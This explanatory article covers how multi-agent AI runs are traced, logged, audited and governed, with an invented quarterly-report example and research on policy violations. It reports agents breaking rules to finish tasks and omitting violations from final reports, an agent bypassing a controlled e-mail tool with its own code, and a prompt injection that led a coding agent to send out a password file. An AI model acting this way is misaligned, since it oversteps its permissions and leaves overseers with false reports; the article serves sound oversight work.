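# Monitoring, replaying and intervening in the runs of multi-agent AI systems

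## What is an agent trajectory, and what counts as a governance violation in one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides, step by step, which actions to take to complete a task. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can query databases, run code, edit files and send messages. Companies now often divide such work among several agents in a multi-agent workflow, where each agent has its own instructions and tools, and the agents pass messages, results or subtasks to one another. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that the share of "action" tools, with which agents directly edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A company that runs these workflows needs a usable description of a run to know what its agents did, whether they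 kept to its rules and the law, and how to stop or correct them when they did not.

### The parts of a run

A *tool call* is a single use of an outside function. The model outputs the tool's name and arguments, the surrounding software executes the call, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, and a *handover* is the step at which one agent passes work to another. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes two designs. In one, control moves to a specialist agent, which then replies to the user. In the other, a manager agent calls specialists as if they were tools and replies to the user itself. Both designs involve a handover as defined here.

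A *step* is one unit of a run: a model call, a tool call, a handover, or an approval by a person. The *trajectory* is the ordered sequence of steps that the run took, and the *trace* is the stored record of it, with inputs, outputs, times and the links between steps. Usage in the field is looser. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. The distinction matters because a trace can lack steps that the trajectory contained.

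OpenAI's *Tracing* includes a real trace in which a root agent started two subagents, one of which ran a command while the other fetched documents. The whole turn took 1 minute 37 seconds and included 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. The trace is a tree that shows which agent made each response and call, and which agent it was working for. Because the two subagents worked at the same time, for 24 and 21 seconds, a separate timeline shows the timing.

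For reasoning about rules a plainer notation is enough. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write a run as a finite sequence

*P* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ), where each step is a triple *s*ᵢ = (type, input, output).

They sort steps into three types by what can go wrong in them. A model call is stochastic, so the same input can yield different outputs, and earlier steps may have put misleading text into that input. A tool call follows a defined format, so the concern is which data it reads, changes or transmits. A handover to another agent is composite because the second agent produces its own path. A person's approval needs no fourth type in their scheme, because a structured yes or no resembles a tool call and a free-text reply is about as predictable as a model's output.

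Whoever builds the system decides how finely to divide a run into steps. If an agent writes a script and the software logs its execution as one tool call, a violation inside the script is invisible at the level of steps. To put the steps in a single sequence, the builder also needs a rule for ordering those that overlap in time, such as by when they began.

### A report that went out

In this invented example of a run, someone asks an orchestrator to prepare the quarterly report and send it to everyone on the distribution list. The orchestrator can call on a research agent, a finance agent and a mail agent. Under a company rule, once any agent in the run has read restricted data, no agent may send anything outside the company unless a person has approved it.

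| Step | Agent | Type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | Orchestrator | Handover to research agent | "Collect competitors' list prices" | Subtask accepted |
| *s*₂ | Research agent | Tool call: web search | Names of four competitors | Table of public prices |
| *s*₃ | Orchestrator | Handover to finance agent | "Get this quarter's revenue by product" | Subtask accepted |
| *s*₄ | Finance agent | Tool call: ledger query | Quarter and product codes | Revenue table, labelled "restricted" |
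| *s*₅ | Orchestrator | Model call | Both tables | Six-page report |
| *s*₆ | Orchestrator | Handover to mail agent | Report and distribution list | Subtask accepted |
| *s*₇ | Mail agent | Tool call: send e-mail | Report and twelve addresses, one at an outside consultancy | "Delivered" |

(A full trace would also hold the model calls in which each agent chose its next action.)

The run completed its task, and everyone on the list received the report, but it also broke the rule. A run violates this policy if there are steps *s*ᵢ and *s*ₖ, with *i* < *k*, such that *s*ᵢ returned restricted data, *s*ₖ sent something outside, and no step between them records a person's approval to send it. Here *i* = 4 and *k* = 7. Each agent stayed within its own permissions, but the order of their steps violated the policy.

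The rule covers reading and sending and applies regardless of what the e-mail contained, so the run would break it even if the orchestrator had left every revenue figure out of the report. A company that finds this too strict can write a narrower rule, but it would then have to check whether restricted information reached the message, which is much harder than checking whether a ledger query came before the e-mail.

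### Task failure and governance violation

A *governance violation* is a run, or part of one, that breaks a policy, whether or not the task succeeds. Small changes to the example show that compliance and task success are independent. If the ledger is offline at *s*₄ and the orchestrator gives up, the task fails but the run breaks no rule. If a manager approves the e-mail between *s*₆ and *s*₇, the task succeeds and the run complies. If the mail agent sends the outside consultancy the wrong quarter's report, the task fails and the run breaks the rule.

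In their formal treatment, Kaptein and colleagues classify each run as a success or a failure, and separately score the likelihood of a violation by testing each proposed action against the path so far. A run that a control system halts counts as a failure. Without this separation, a system that blocked every task would look perfect because it would never permit a violation, even though it would never produce a report.

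An agent's closing message is weak evidence that it succeeded. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

An agent can complete its task and still violate a policy. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task in τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated airline and retail customers under written company policies. A language model then compared the full transcripts with the policies. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained some violation. Models completed 18% to 58% of tasks in all four attempts on the benchmark's own scoring, but 2% to 24% when runs with violations didn't count as successes.

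Those figures probably overestimate governance violations in the sense used here, because the test also disqualified runs in which the agent left a customer's question unanswered or misreported data, which may or may not break a company rule. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the models under test. But the authors examined 131 of the cases by hand and found real breaches of policy among them, so strict marking does not fully explain the overlap.

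A failing score can also be misleading. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem from the successor benchmark, failed the test after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. Whether using a loophole is a violation depends on the policy's wording, so it can't be determined from the task score.

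### Recording, monitoring, intervening

*Recording* stores the steps. *Monitoring* evaluates steps or whole trajectories against policies and reports the result. *Intervening* changes the run, for example by blocking a step, pausing for approval or stopping an agent. In the quarterly-report run, recording alone would leave seven rows for an auditor to read later. A monitor could raise an alert at *s*₇, or even at *s*₆, when the mail agent receives the report together with an outside address, but only an intervention would stop the e-mail from being sent.

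Writers often group these activities together. The non-profit Partnership on AI defines "real-time failure detection" as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and then either halts the run or refers it to a person. That is a sensible description of a finished product, but in practice an organisation may have one part without the next. OpenAI's tracing system builds a trace only after a turn has ended, so a monitor that read only traces would detect an e-mail after it had been sent (a separate stream of live events shows progress during the turn). A company that rents its agents from a supplier may receive logs but be unable to intercept actions. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such a company can detect violations but cannot prevent them.

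Srikumar and Nguyen consider the objection that companies should confine agents with sandboxes and limits on what they can do, instead of monitoring them. They answer that constraints assume one can predict the failures, and that monitoring is for the failures nobody predicted. This seems right, but it supports using both constraints and monitoring.

### Why testing before deployment cannot settle compliance

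With conventional software, a company can test a fixed workflow and expect the same sequence of operations in use. An agent's sequence is set only during the run, as the model chooses tools, arguments and order, partly based on what earlier steps returned.

The variation is measurable even in very simple settings. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) put 200 questions, ten times each, to agents built on four models. The agents could only search, retrieve a text, and give the answer. They took an average of between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions over ten runs of the same question, depending on the model.

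Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found steadier behaviour in 1,140 runs of office tasks such as scheduling meetings and searching e-mail. The agents mostly called tools in the same order from run to run, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The arguments they passed to those tools varied more, with a similarity of 0.69. Yagubyan calls this variation benign because it did not predict whether the task succeeded, but it can still matter for compliance. The recipients of an e-mail are an argument, so two runs can call the same seven tools in the same order and differ only in whether the consultancy's address is on the recipient list.

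Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and the spread may be narrower today, but it is unlikely to vanish. Developers can set a model's "temperature", which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that runs can still take different paths, because tools may return different results and small differences in floating-point arithmetic and hardware can change the model's output even when the history is the same.

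Tests can still estimate how often a workflow breaks a rule, but the estimate is coarse when violations are rare. If a workflow violates a policy in one run out of a hundred, the chance that a hundred independent test runs show no violations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At a thousand runs a month, the company should then expect about ten violations a month, even though the workflow passed every test. This also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and they may not, because a support ticket or web page that an agent reads next month can contain instructions that no tester imagined.

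Some policies can be settled in advance. Whether an agent has a named owner, or whether anyone has altered its definition since it was registered, depends only on the agent, and Kaptein and colleagues would check policies like these before a task begins. The rule about the quarterly report can't be settled in advance, because it depends on what happens earlier and later in the same run.

### What prompts, permissions and approval leave open

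Companies can already control agents through prompts, access permissions and human approval. Stating the rule in a prompt makes a breach less likely, but it cannot stop an agent that proposes the forbidden step anyway. Access permissions can block whole classes of action, such as all e-mail to outside addresses, but in their usual form they ignore what an agent did earlier, so they cannot allow a message before the ledger query and forbid it afterwards. Human approval lets a person judge a particular step, but it does not establish whether the earlier steps already contain a violation, and a reviewer with a long queue may not really read the requests.

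When a prompt fails to prevent a violation, the agent has usually noticed the rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces and instructed them to keep going until the task was complete. Almost all the violations came after the rule had appeared in a tool result, and in most of the runs the researchers judged, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Agents broke rules they came across in the work environment more often than the same rules stated by the user, and their final reports often did not disclose the violation. In the procurement tasks of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents under pressure to finish also worked around compliance rules, but they openly justified doing so.

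How well approval works depends on how the person behaves. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gave agents tasks that were impossible within the rules. Adding prompts and software that pushed the agent to continue raised the violation rate from 38.9% to 68.8% across three open-weights models. When the simulated user stayed silent, simply agreed, or left the decision to the agent, the agent broke the rule to finish. When the user asked for the basis of each action, the agent left the task unfinished and reported back.

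## How are the steps of several agents recorded, and what must be kept?

To apply the rule about the quarterly report, an auditor needs a record that shows both the ledger query and the e-mail, in the right order and as parts of the same run. But the finance agent and the mail agent may run in different programs, on different machines or at different companies, and each may keep its own log. Whether the auditor gets a usable record depends largely on where the recording software runs and whether anything links the agents' logs.

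### Recording in the framework, at a gateway and in the operating system

The obvious place to record steps is inside the *agent framework*, the library that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. The framework holds the prompt, the available tools, the model's reply and the agent's name, so its log explains a step better than any other. But the log doesn't cover what happens outside the framework. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that when an agent runs a script, the framework may log a successful "execute script" call and nothing about the files the script opened or the programs it started. Recording inside a framework also breaks easily. For example, the Strands Agents documentation page *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* describes tracing code that patches private internals of another library, and the patches work only with version 1 of that library.

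A *gateway* is a program that relays tool calls between agents and their tools. Many tools now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Its version of 28 July 2026 requires each web request to name its method and tool in the headers, so a gateway can authorise a call without reading the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers reject a request whose headers and body disagree, according to the announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway would log the ledger query and the e-mail in one place, even if different teams built the finance agent and the mail agent. The headers don't list the e-mail's recipients, so the gateway would have to read the body to find the consultancy's address among the twelve. It would also miss work on local files, any script that contacts a mail server directly, and model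 calls unless the company routed those through it too.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes an open-source recorder for agent runs, argues that recording the traffic has an advantage over even a good framework log because it captures what the software actually sent, while the log contains only what the framework reported.

Programs need the operating system to open files, start other programs or connect to a network, so recording there is the hardest to avoid. AgentSight does this with eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. One set of probes reads the agent's exchanges with the model in unencrypted form, and another records the file access, program launches and network connections that follow. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to read a password file and send it to an outside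 server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence in 521 events, which it merged into 37.

Low-level events mean little without the model's reply that led to them. AgentSight links the two by checking whether the program that acted descends from the agent's program, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply reappears in the event. Zheng and colleagues write that these signals "definitively establish causal relationships". That claim is too strong, because two subagents in the same program can act within the same half-second, and a script can open files not named in the model's reply.

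AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average (range 0.4% to 4.9%). The researchers ran each task only three times with the recorder and three times without it, and a model's response time varies anyway, so the figures support only the conclusion that the slowdown is small. The method also needs access to the machine an agent runs on, so it can't record agents that run on a supplier's machines.

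For the e-mail rule, a gateway is probably the best single place to record, as long as the company blocks other routes to its mail server. If agents write and run their own code, the company also needs records from the operating system.

### How a run keeps one identity across several agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the data programs emit about their own operation. Its basic unit is the *span*, the record of one operation, with a name, start time, end time and identifier. A span also carries a trace identifier, which all spans of the run share, and the identifier of its *parent*, the span of the operation that started it. Software can use the parent links to rebuild the tree of which operation started which.

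These identifiers have to travel with each request. An example in the Model Context Protocol documentation attaches this value to a tool call:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits give the format version. The 32 characters after them identify the trace, and the next 16 identify the caller's span. The final 01 means the caller is recording this trace.

When the orchestrator hands the report to the mail agent, it creates a span for the handover and puts the trace identifier and that span's identifier into the request. The mail agent keeps the trace identifier and records the handover as the parent of its own spans. When it then calls the e-mail tool, it sends the same trace identifier with its own span as the new parent. The Model Context Protocol specifies the name and place of the field that carries these identifiers in a message, because the link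 would break if two programs used different names. Cole's *Meta Field Propagation Conventions* sets out the same convention for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects programs such as code editors to agents. Honeycomb, a company that sells tracing software, advises that the calling agent record the handover and the called agent record its own steps under its own name.

If one component fails to pass on the identifier, the record of the run splits into two traces. The mail agent would start a new trace, the ledger query would stay in the old one, and a check of either trace alone would find no violation. Any program can also copy the identifier into a request, so it cannot be used to verify who set it, and a faulty or hostile agent can attach its steps to somebody else's run.

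MCP users now depend more on trace identifiers because the July version removed the session identifier that each request used to carry. A server that must remember something between calls instead issues a handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. This improves auditing because a log can capture the handle as part of the call.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions and their status

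OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for naming operations and fields, so that different tools can read the same trace. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes the operations `create_agent`, `invoke_agent`, `execute_tool` and `chat`. Its fields cover the agent's name and version, the model requested and the model that answered, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and an identifier for the conversation. It also distinguishes a call to a remote agent from a call to an agent in the same program, which helps a reader see where the company's own recording may end. A later version of the page adds `invoke_workflow` for an entire workflow.

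OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. They have the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. MCP has deprecated its own logging feature and directs developers who need structured logs to OpenTelemetry, so more systems are starting to rely on a format that may still change.

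Those changes can disable a policy check without any error message. Greptime (2026), which makes a database for such records, lists changes for generative AI in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. After the upgrade, a check that looks for the old name will find no matches and report no violations. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, software built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old format unless the user opts into the new one. Agents from different teams may therefore write different versions into the same trace, and a company has to translate them into one format before it checks anything.

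### The quarterly report as a log

The invented quarterly-report run from the previous section would look roughly like this. All rows share one trace identifier, and the orchestrator's span, number 01, covers the whole run. The company added the last column itself.

| Step | Span | Parent | Operation | Seconds from start | Sensitivity of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | 02 | 01 | `invoke_agent` research | 0.8–9.6 | Public |
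| *s*₂ | 03 | 02 | `execute_tool` web search | 2.1–8.9 | Public |
| *s*₃ | 04 | 01 | `invoke_agent` finance | 9.8–15.0 | Restricted |
| *s*₄ | 05 | 04 | `execute_tool` ledger query | 11.3–14.2 | Restricted |
| *s*₅ | 06 | 01 | `chat` | 15.1–31.7 | Restricted |
| *s*₆ | 07 | 01 | `invoke_agent` mail | 31.9–36.4 | Delivery notice only |
| *s*₇ | 08 | 07 | `execute_tool` send e-mail | 33.0–35.8 | Delivery notice only |

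An engineer who wants to know why the run took so long can stop here, because writing the report at *s*₅ took almost half the time. An auditor cannot. OpenTelemetry's field lists for creating and invoking agents include nothing for the authority behind an action, the sensitivity of data, a person's approval or the version of a policy, so the company has to define those fields itself. For the e-mail at *s*₇ they might read:

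| Added field | Value at *s*₇ | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Requested by a named analyst, passed on by the orchestrator | Whether that person was entitled to send the report |
| Restricted data read earlier | Yes, at *s*₄ | Whether the rule applies |
| Recipients | Eleven inside the company, one outside | Whether the e-mail left the company |
| Approval | None | Whether the exception applies |
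| Policy version | External messages, version 3 | Which wording was in force |
| Result of policy check | No check ran | Whether the control failed or was absent |

The record of who authorized a step is easily lost as work passes from one agent to another. An MCP request names the client application and its version, but not the person it works for. If all agents log in to the ledger through one shared account, the ledger's log cannot show which agent acted. The trace therefore has to record the whole chain of authority, from the analyst to the orchestrator to the mail agent.

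The record of an approval must include the arguments that were approved as well as the "yes". If a manager approves an e-mail to eleven colleagues and the agent then adds the consultancy to the recipients, the approval should no longer count, but the log can't reveal the change unless it stores the approved arguments. The July version of MCP makes this easier. When a tool needs confirmation in the middle of a call (the announcement's example is "Delete 3 files?"), the client repeats the original call with the answer attached, so a gateway can record the action and the answer together. The company still has to record who answered.

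It should also keep the evidence from which it derived such values. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance workflow in which a case with three or more problems must go to a more senior person. One agent finds four problems, later agents resolve or reclassify three of them, and the routing step receives a count of one. An auditor with only that count would see no reason to escalate the case. Kurady and colleagues therefore recompute such quantities from the original records. Similarly, the quarterly report's "restricted" label should come from the ledger's label at *s*₄, not from an agent's opinion of the finished text.

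### Which step came first?

The rule about the quarterly report depends on the order of events, which can be uncertain when several agents run at once. Suppose the orchestrator starts the finance agent and the mail agent at the same moment, and the mail agent sends last quarter's report while the finance agent queries the ledger. If the query came first, the e-mail broke the rule.

Timestamps may not show which of two events on different machines happened first, because the machines' clocks differ slightly. If each clock can be wrong by up to ε, two timestamps establish the order only when they are more than 2ε apart. With clocks accurate to 50 milliseconds, a gap of 80 milliseconds between a query on one machine and an e-mail on the other is too short to establish which came first.

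Messages are firmer evidence of order than clocks. Under Leslie Lamport's 1978 definition, event *a* happened before event *b* if both belong to the same process and *a* came earlier, if *a* is the sending of a message and *b* its receipt, or if a chain of such pairs leads from *a* to *b*. Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. In the original run, the ledger returned its table to the finance agent, the finance agent replied to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator wrote the report and passed it to the mail agent. Since every link is a message or a later action by the same agent, the query (*s*₄) preceded the e-mail (*s*₇) whatever the clocks showed. The tree of parents does not show this order, because the two steps are on separate branches. To prove order, a log must also record replies and the sequence in which each agent sent and received messages.

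A company can avoid much of the difficulty by routing all tool calls through one gateway that numbers them on arrival, although every agent then depends on that gateway. For calls that remain concurrent, somebody has to decide what the policy means. Under a strict reading, the e-mail is a violation unless the log shows that it was sent before the ledger query.

The order of steps also affects which one appears to be at fault. In a variant of the insurance example, a case starts with four problems and two steps each remove one. The first step to run leaves three, so the case still goes to the senior person. The second leaves two, so it no longer does. As Kurady and colleagues note, swapping the steps swaps the apparent culprit, so an investigator who blames the step that brought the count below three is blaming it only because it ran second.

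### What a hash chain proves

An auditor also has to trust that nobody changed the log afterwards. The usual protection relies on a *hash function* H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In practice nobody can find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry in the log, the recorder computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

starting from a fixed value *h*₀. Each fingerprint thus depends on the present entry and on all earlier ones.

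Suppose someone changes the label in *e*₄ from "restricted" to "public". The auditor recomputes *h*₄ and gets a different value, which changes *h*₅, *h*₆ and *h*₇. An auditor who holds a reliable copy of *h*₇ can therefore detect whether any of the seven entries has been changed, deleted or swapped.

The protection depends on that reliable copy, because a person who controls the whole log can alter *e*₄, recompute the later fingerprints and present a consistent chain. The company therefore has to keep the latest fingerprint where that person cannot change it, for example with another organisation. NovaFabric adds digital signatures, timestamps and an append-only log for this purpose. Its verifier can still report a record as intact but not trusted, since a signature on an unchanged record is only as trustworthy as the signer's identity.

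Even with a copy held elsewhere, a chain cannot prove that the entries were true. If the finance agent's software labels restricted data as public when it records them, the chain preserves the wrong label. The chain also preserves the order in which the recorder wrote the entries, which may differ from the order in which concurrent steps happened. Someone could also remove *e*₇ and leave the first six entries as a valid chain, so the auditor needs a copy of the last fingerprint or a closing entry that marks the end of the run.

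The chain also shows no gap when the recorder misses a step. By default, NovaFabric's capture "fails open", so the agent keeps running if the recorder hits an error. That is sensible for an agent that summarises meetings, but for e-mail to outsiders, a company may prefer a gateway that sends each message only after writing the log entry.

### Steps that leave no entry

Generated code leaves the largest gap in a log of tool calls, because a whole script can appear as one step. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes its own function for sending e-mail and so bypasses the e-mail tool that the company controls. In March 2026 they wrote that most agents in companies could not yet run code without restrictions, but coding agents are the obvious exception.

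Memory can carry a violation from one run into another. For example, a finance agent might query the ledger on Monday and save a note about revenue to its long-term memory, then use the note in an email to a customer on Tuesday. Tuesday's trace contains no ledger query, so that trace alone doesn't show that the revenue information came from the ledger. To catch this, the company has to log each memory read and write as a step, and keep each note's sensitivity label and the identifier of the run that produced it.

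Reasoning often goes unlogged as well. Many providers return only a summary of the text a model generates while working towards an answer, or leave it out entirely. Version 1.41 of the OpenTelemetry conventions added a count of reasoning tokens, according to Greptime, but this measures the amount of text, not its content. The missing reasoning matters little for most rules about actions, since an auditor can establish that an e-mail was sent without knowing why, but it makes intent harder to investigate.

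A third-party agent may appear in the company's trace only as a request and a reply. The company can pass its trace identifier to the supplier, but the supplier normally keeps its own spans. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same problem at a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, where several parties hold the records and do not share them. Even the model's identity can be uncertain. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider named in a span may differ from the actual one, because some services pass requests on to models hosted elsewhere.

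### What logging costs, and whose data it copies

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between a bank's agents would make storage and processing impractically expensive. Logs grow quickly because a model usually receives the whole conversation again at each call. If each of 50 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation ends at 50,000 tokens, but a log that stores the full input every time holds 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000. Storing each message once and referring to it later avoids most of this repetition. Operating-system capture also produces large volumes. AgentSight recorded 3,153 events for a team of six coding agents, even after merging.

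Srikumar and Nguyen suggest heavier logging for riskier uses, and they cite network security, where companies log perhaps one packet in a thousand. Such sampling works poorly for rules about sequences. If a recorder keeps each step with a one-in-ten chance, independently of the others, it keeps both the ledger query and the e-mail in only one run out of a hundred. Keeping every step of one run in ten preserves ten times as many violations. Srikumar and Nguyen also advise against capturing every tool call, which seems risky wherever a rule depends on earlier steps. A short entry for every tool call, with the full contents only for sensitive ones, would save most of the storage and keep the sequence.

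Privacy, like cost, is a reason to record less. In the quarterly-report run, restricted revenue figures appear in the ledger's output, in the input and output of the model call at *s*₅, and in the inputs of the two steps after it. A complete trace therefore contains the figures five times, and an employee who is allowed to read traces but not the ledger can find them there. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers not to record instructions, inputs and outputs by default, and gives storage costs, regulation and separate access rights as reasons. Under that default, the trace would show that the mail agent used the e-mail tool but omit the message that contains the addresses.

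OpenTelemetry lets developers write the contents into the spans, which it considers suitable for test environments. They can also store the contents elsewhere and put a reference in the span, which it recommends for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. The second option suits audits better because the company can let engineers read the steps and reserve the contents for a few investigators, but OpenTelemetry has not yet standardized how to write the reference. Its conventions also allow software to shorten long messages, so a recorded recipient list may be missing an address that investigators need.

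A company must sometimes delete personal data. It can do so without breaking a hash chain if it puts only a hash of the contents into the chain and keeps the contents outside it. Short contents such as e-mail addresses need a random value mixed in before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash a list of likely addresses and compare the results. When the company deletes the contents, it also deletes the random value.

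### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal requirements for such logs, but they apply only to *high-risk* systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or price their health insurance, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. The workflow for the quarterly report would not qualify as high-risk, but a workflow that used the same agents to rank job applicants would.

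| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (whoever develops the system or markets it under its own name) | Build the system so that it automatically records events over its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it, including monitoring, overriding and stopping it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
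| 26 | Deployer (whoever uses the system professionally) | Assign competent people to oversight, monitor operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 describes the purpose of the log but leaves its format open, and it does not mention agents, spans or hash chains. The recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, and these include the people who verified a result. For other systems, the Act does not expressly require a record of each approval, but without one a company would struggle to show that the oversight under Articles 14 and 26 took place.

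When a workflow spans several companies, Articles 19 and 26 don't require any of them to keep logs that were never "under its control". A deployer that rents an agent may hold only its own requests and the replies, while the supplier holds the rest. The deployer should therefore secure access to the supplier's logs by contract.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Papers from before the amendment, including the one by Kaptein and colleagues, give the original date of August 2026.

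Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance over legislation. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which asks organisations to limit agents' risks in advance, make people accountable for them, and apply technical controls and monitoring.

The six months in the AI Act are a minimum, and other law can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions include these logs in the records they must already keep under financial regulation. EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and the AI Act expressly gives this limit precedence. A single fixed period also works poorly for agents with memory. If a note from the ledger stays in memory for a year but the company deletes the original trace after six months, nobody can later establish where the note came from. The company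 should therefore keep the entry that records the note's origin for as long as it keeps the note.

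## How can every step be permitted and the whole run still break a rule?

A program that checks whether each step in the log of the quarterly-report run was permitted will find nothing wrong, even if the log is complete and accurate, because only the combination of steps breaks the rule.

Kurady and colleagues use the term *compositional policy violation* for a run that breaks the policy governing the workflow even though every step satisfies the policy that applies to it. No component has a bug, and no agent exceeds its instructions. Their paper works through invented examples, mostly from commercial insurance, and proposes a design for a detector, but it reports no experiment. Three of the four authors give e-mail addresses at RunCtrl, a company in this market, so they may have a commercial interest in the conclusion that step-level checks fall short. The core of their argument is logical,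 though, so readers can check it themselves.

### Why a more accurate check does not help

A step-level check is a function *c* of one step and the state visible at that step. If two steps look the same to it, it has to return the same verdict for both. Suppose the mail agent sends an identical message to the same twelve addresses in two runs, A and B. In run A the finance agent queried the ledger beforehand, and in run B nobody did. If the check has access only to the e-mail step, then

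*c*(e-mail in A) = *c*(e-mail in B),

although run A breaks the rule and run B does not. Whatever the check returns, it is wrong about one of them. A better model or more training data cannot change this, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two runs. The company can only choose which error it prefers, by blocking every outside e-mail or allowing them all.

Adding more step-level checks also raises the risk of flagging a compliant run. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out that if each of *n* calls has an independent probability *p* of a false alarm, the chance of flagging a compliant run is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The runs in one of its tests averaged about 15 calls. At that length, a check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls would flag 14% of compliant runs.

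### Authority creep

The insurance workflow from the previous section is an example of *authority creep*. The first agent finds four problems, which the policy calls material exceptions: an expired certificate, two locations reported under one address, an unclassified past loss, and a discrepancy in the floor area. The count later falls to one, below the threshold of three for escalation, so the case is not escalated.

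Later steps remove three of the four exceptions, one at a time. The first corrects the address and treats the two locations as the same property. The second matches the past loss to a claim already on file and removes it as a duplicate. The third finds the floor-area discrepancy within a 5% tolerance and classifies it as immaterial.

Together, the steps decided who reviews the case, although each stayed within its authority and none had the authority to make that decision. The routing step has the rule and the final count, but not the link between that count and the evidence behind it. The fix is to trace the count backwards and recompute it from the original documents, using the policy's definition of an exception.

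The run in the example may not have broken the policy. Kurady and colleagues distinguish correcting an error, which has one right answer, from making a judgement call, where another decision would also have been reasonable. They count only judgement calls as authority creep. If the two locations are one property and the loss is a duplicate, two of the three removals corrected errors. At most two exceptions then remain, whatever one decides about the floor area, and the case never needed escalating. The run breaks the policy only if at least two of the removals were wrong, so anyone recounting the exceptions has to judge the removals again.

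Assigning blame is even harder. The step that appears responsible depends on the order of the steps, as the previous section explained, and asking what would have happened without a particular step does not help either. If the insurer leaves out any one of the three steps, the count still ends at two and the case still goes unescalated, so by this test none of them caused the failure. The insurer would have to leave out two steps to change the outcome. An investigator would probably learn more by asking who allowed the routing step to rely on a count that other steps could reduce.

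### Threshold laundering

In *threshold laundering*, a check applies the right limit too early. An insurer refers any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years to an underwriting manager before quoting. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the check sends the account to automatic quoting. A later document adds a closed claim of $75,000 from the same five years. The total is now $285,000, but no later step compares it with the limit.

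The check applied the referral rule without the later claim, and the agent that processed the second document had that claim but no referral rule to apply. The insurer can fix this by applying the existing rule again to the final total before it commits itself.

Kurady and colleagues accept that moving the check to the end works for a single quantity, but argue that this does not generalise, because losses, premiums and exposure become final at different steps. In their view, a check that covers all three is already a check on the whole account.

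This is partly a matter of labels. All the changes that affect the quote come before it, so if the account record shows $285,000 just before the quote, a check on that one step will find the breach without using the history. The example therefore shows only that a step-level check can be in the wrong place, not that no such check could work.

### Cumulative sum violations

Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. In one day, it makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the first limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the second. Kurady and colleagues call this a *cumulative sum violation*. A check on one purchase doesn't include the amounts of the others, and no step in this workflow applies the daily limit, so the fix is to add a check on the daily total.

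The parts can be of different kinds. A loan application can pass separate checks on income verification, loan amount and debt ratio while its combined risk score, which no component calculates, exceeds the limit.

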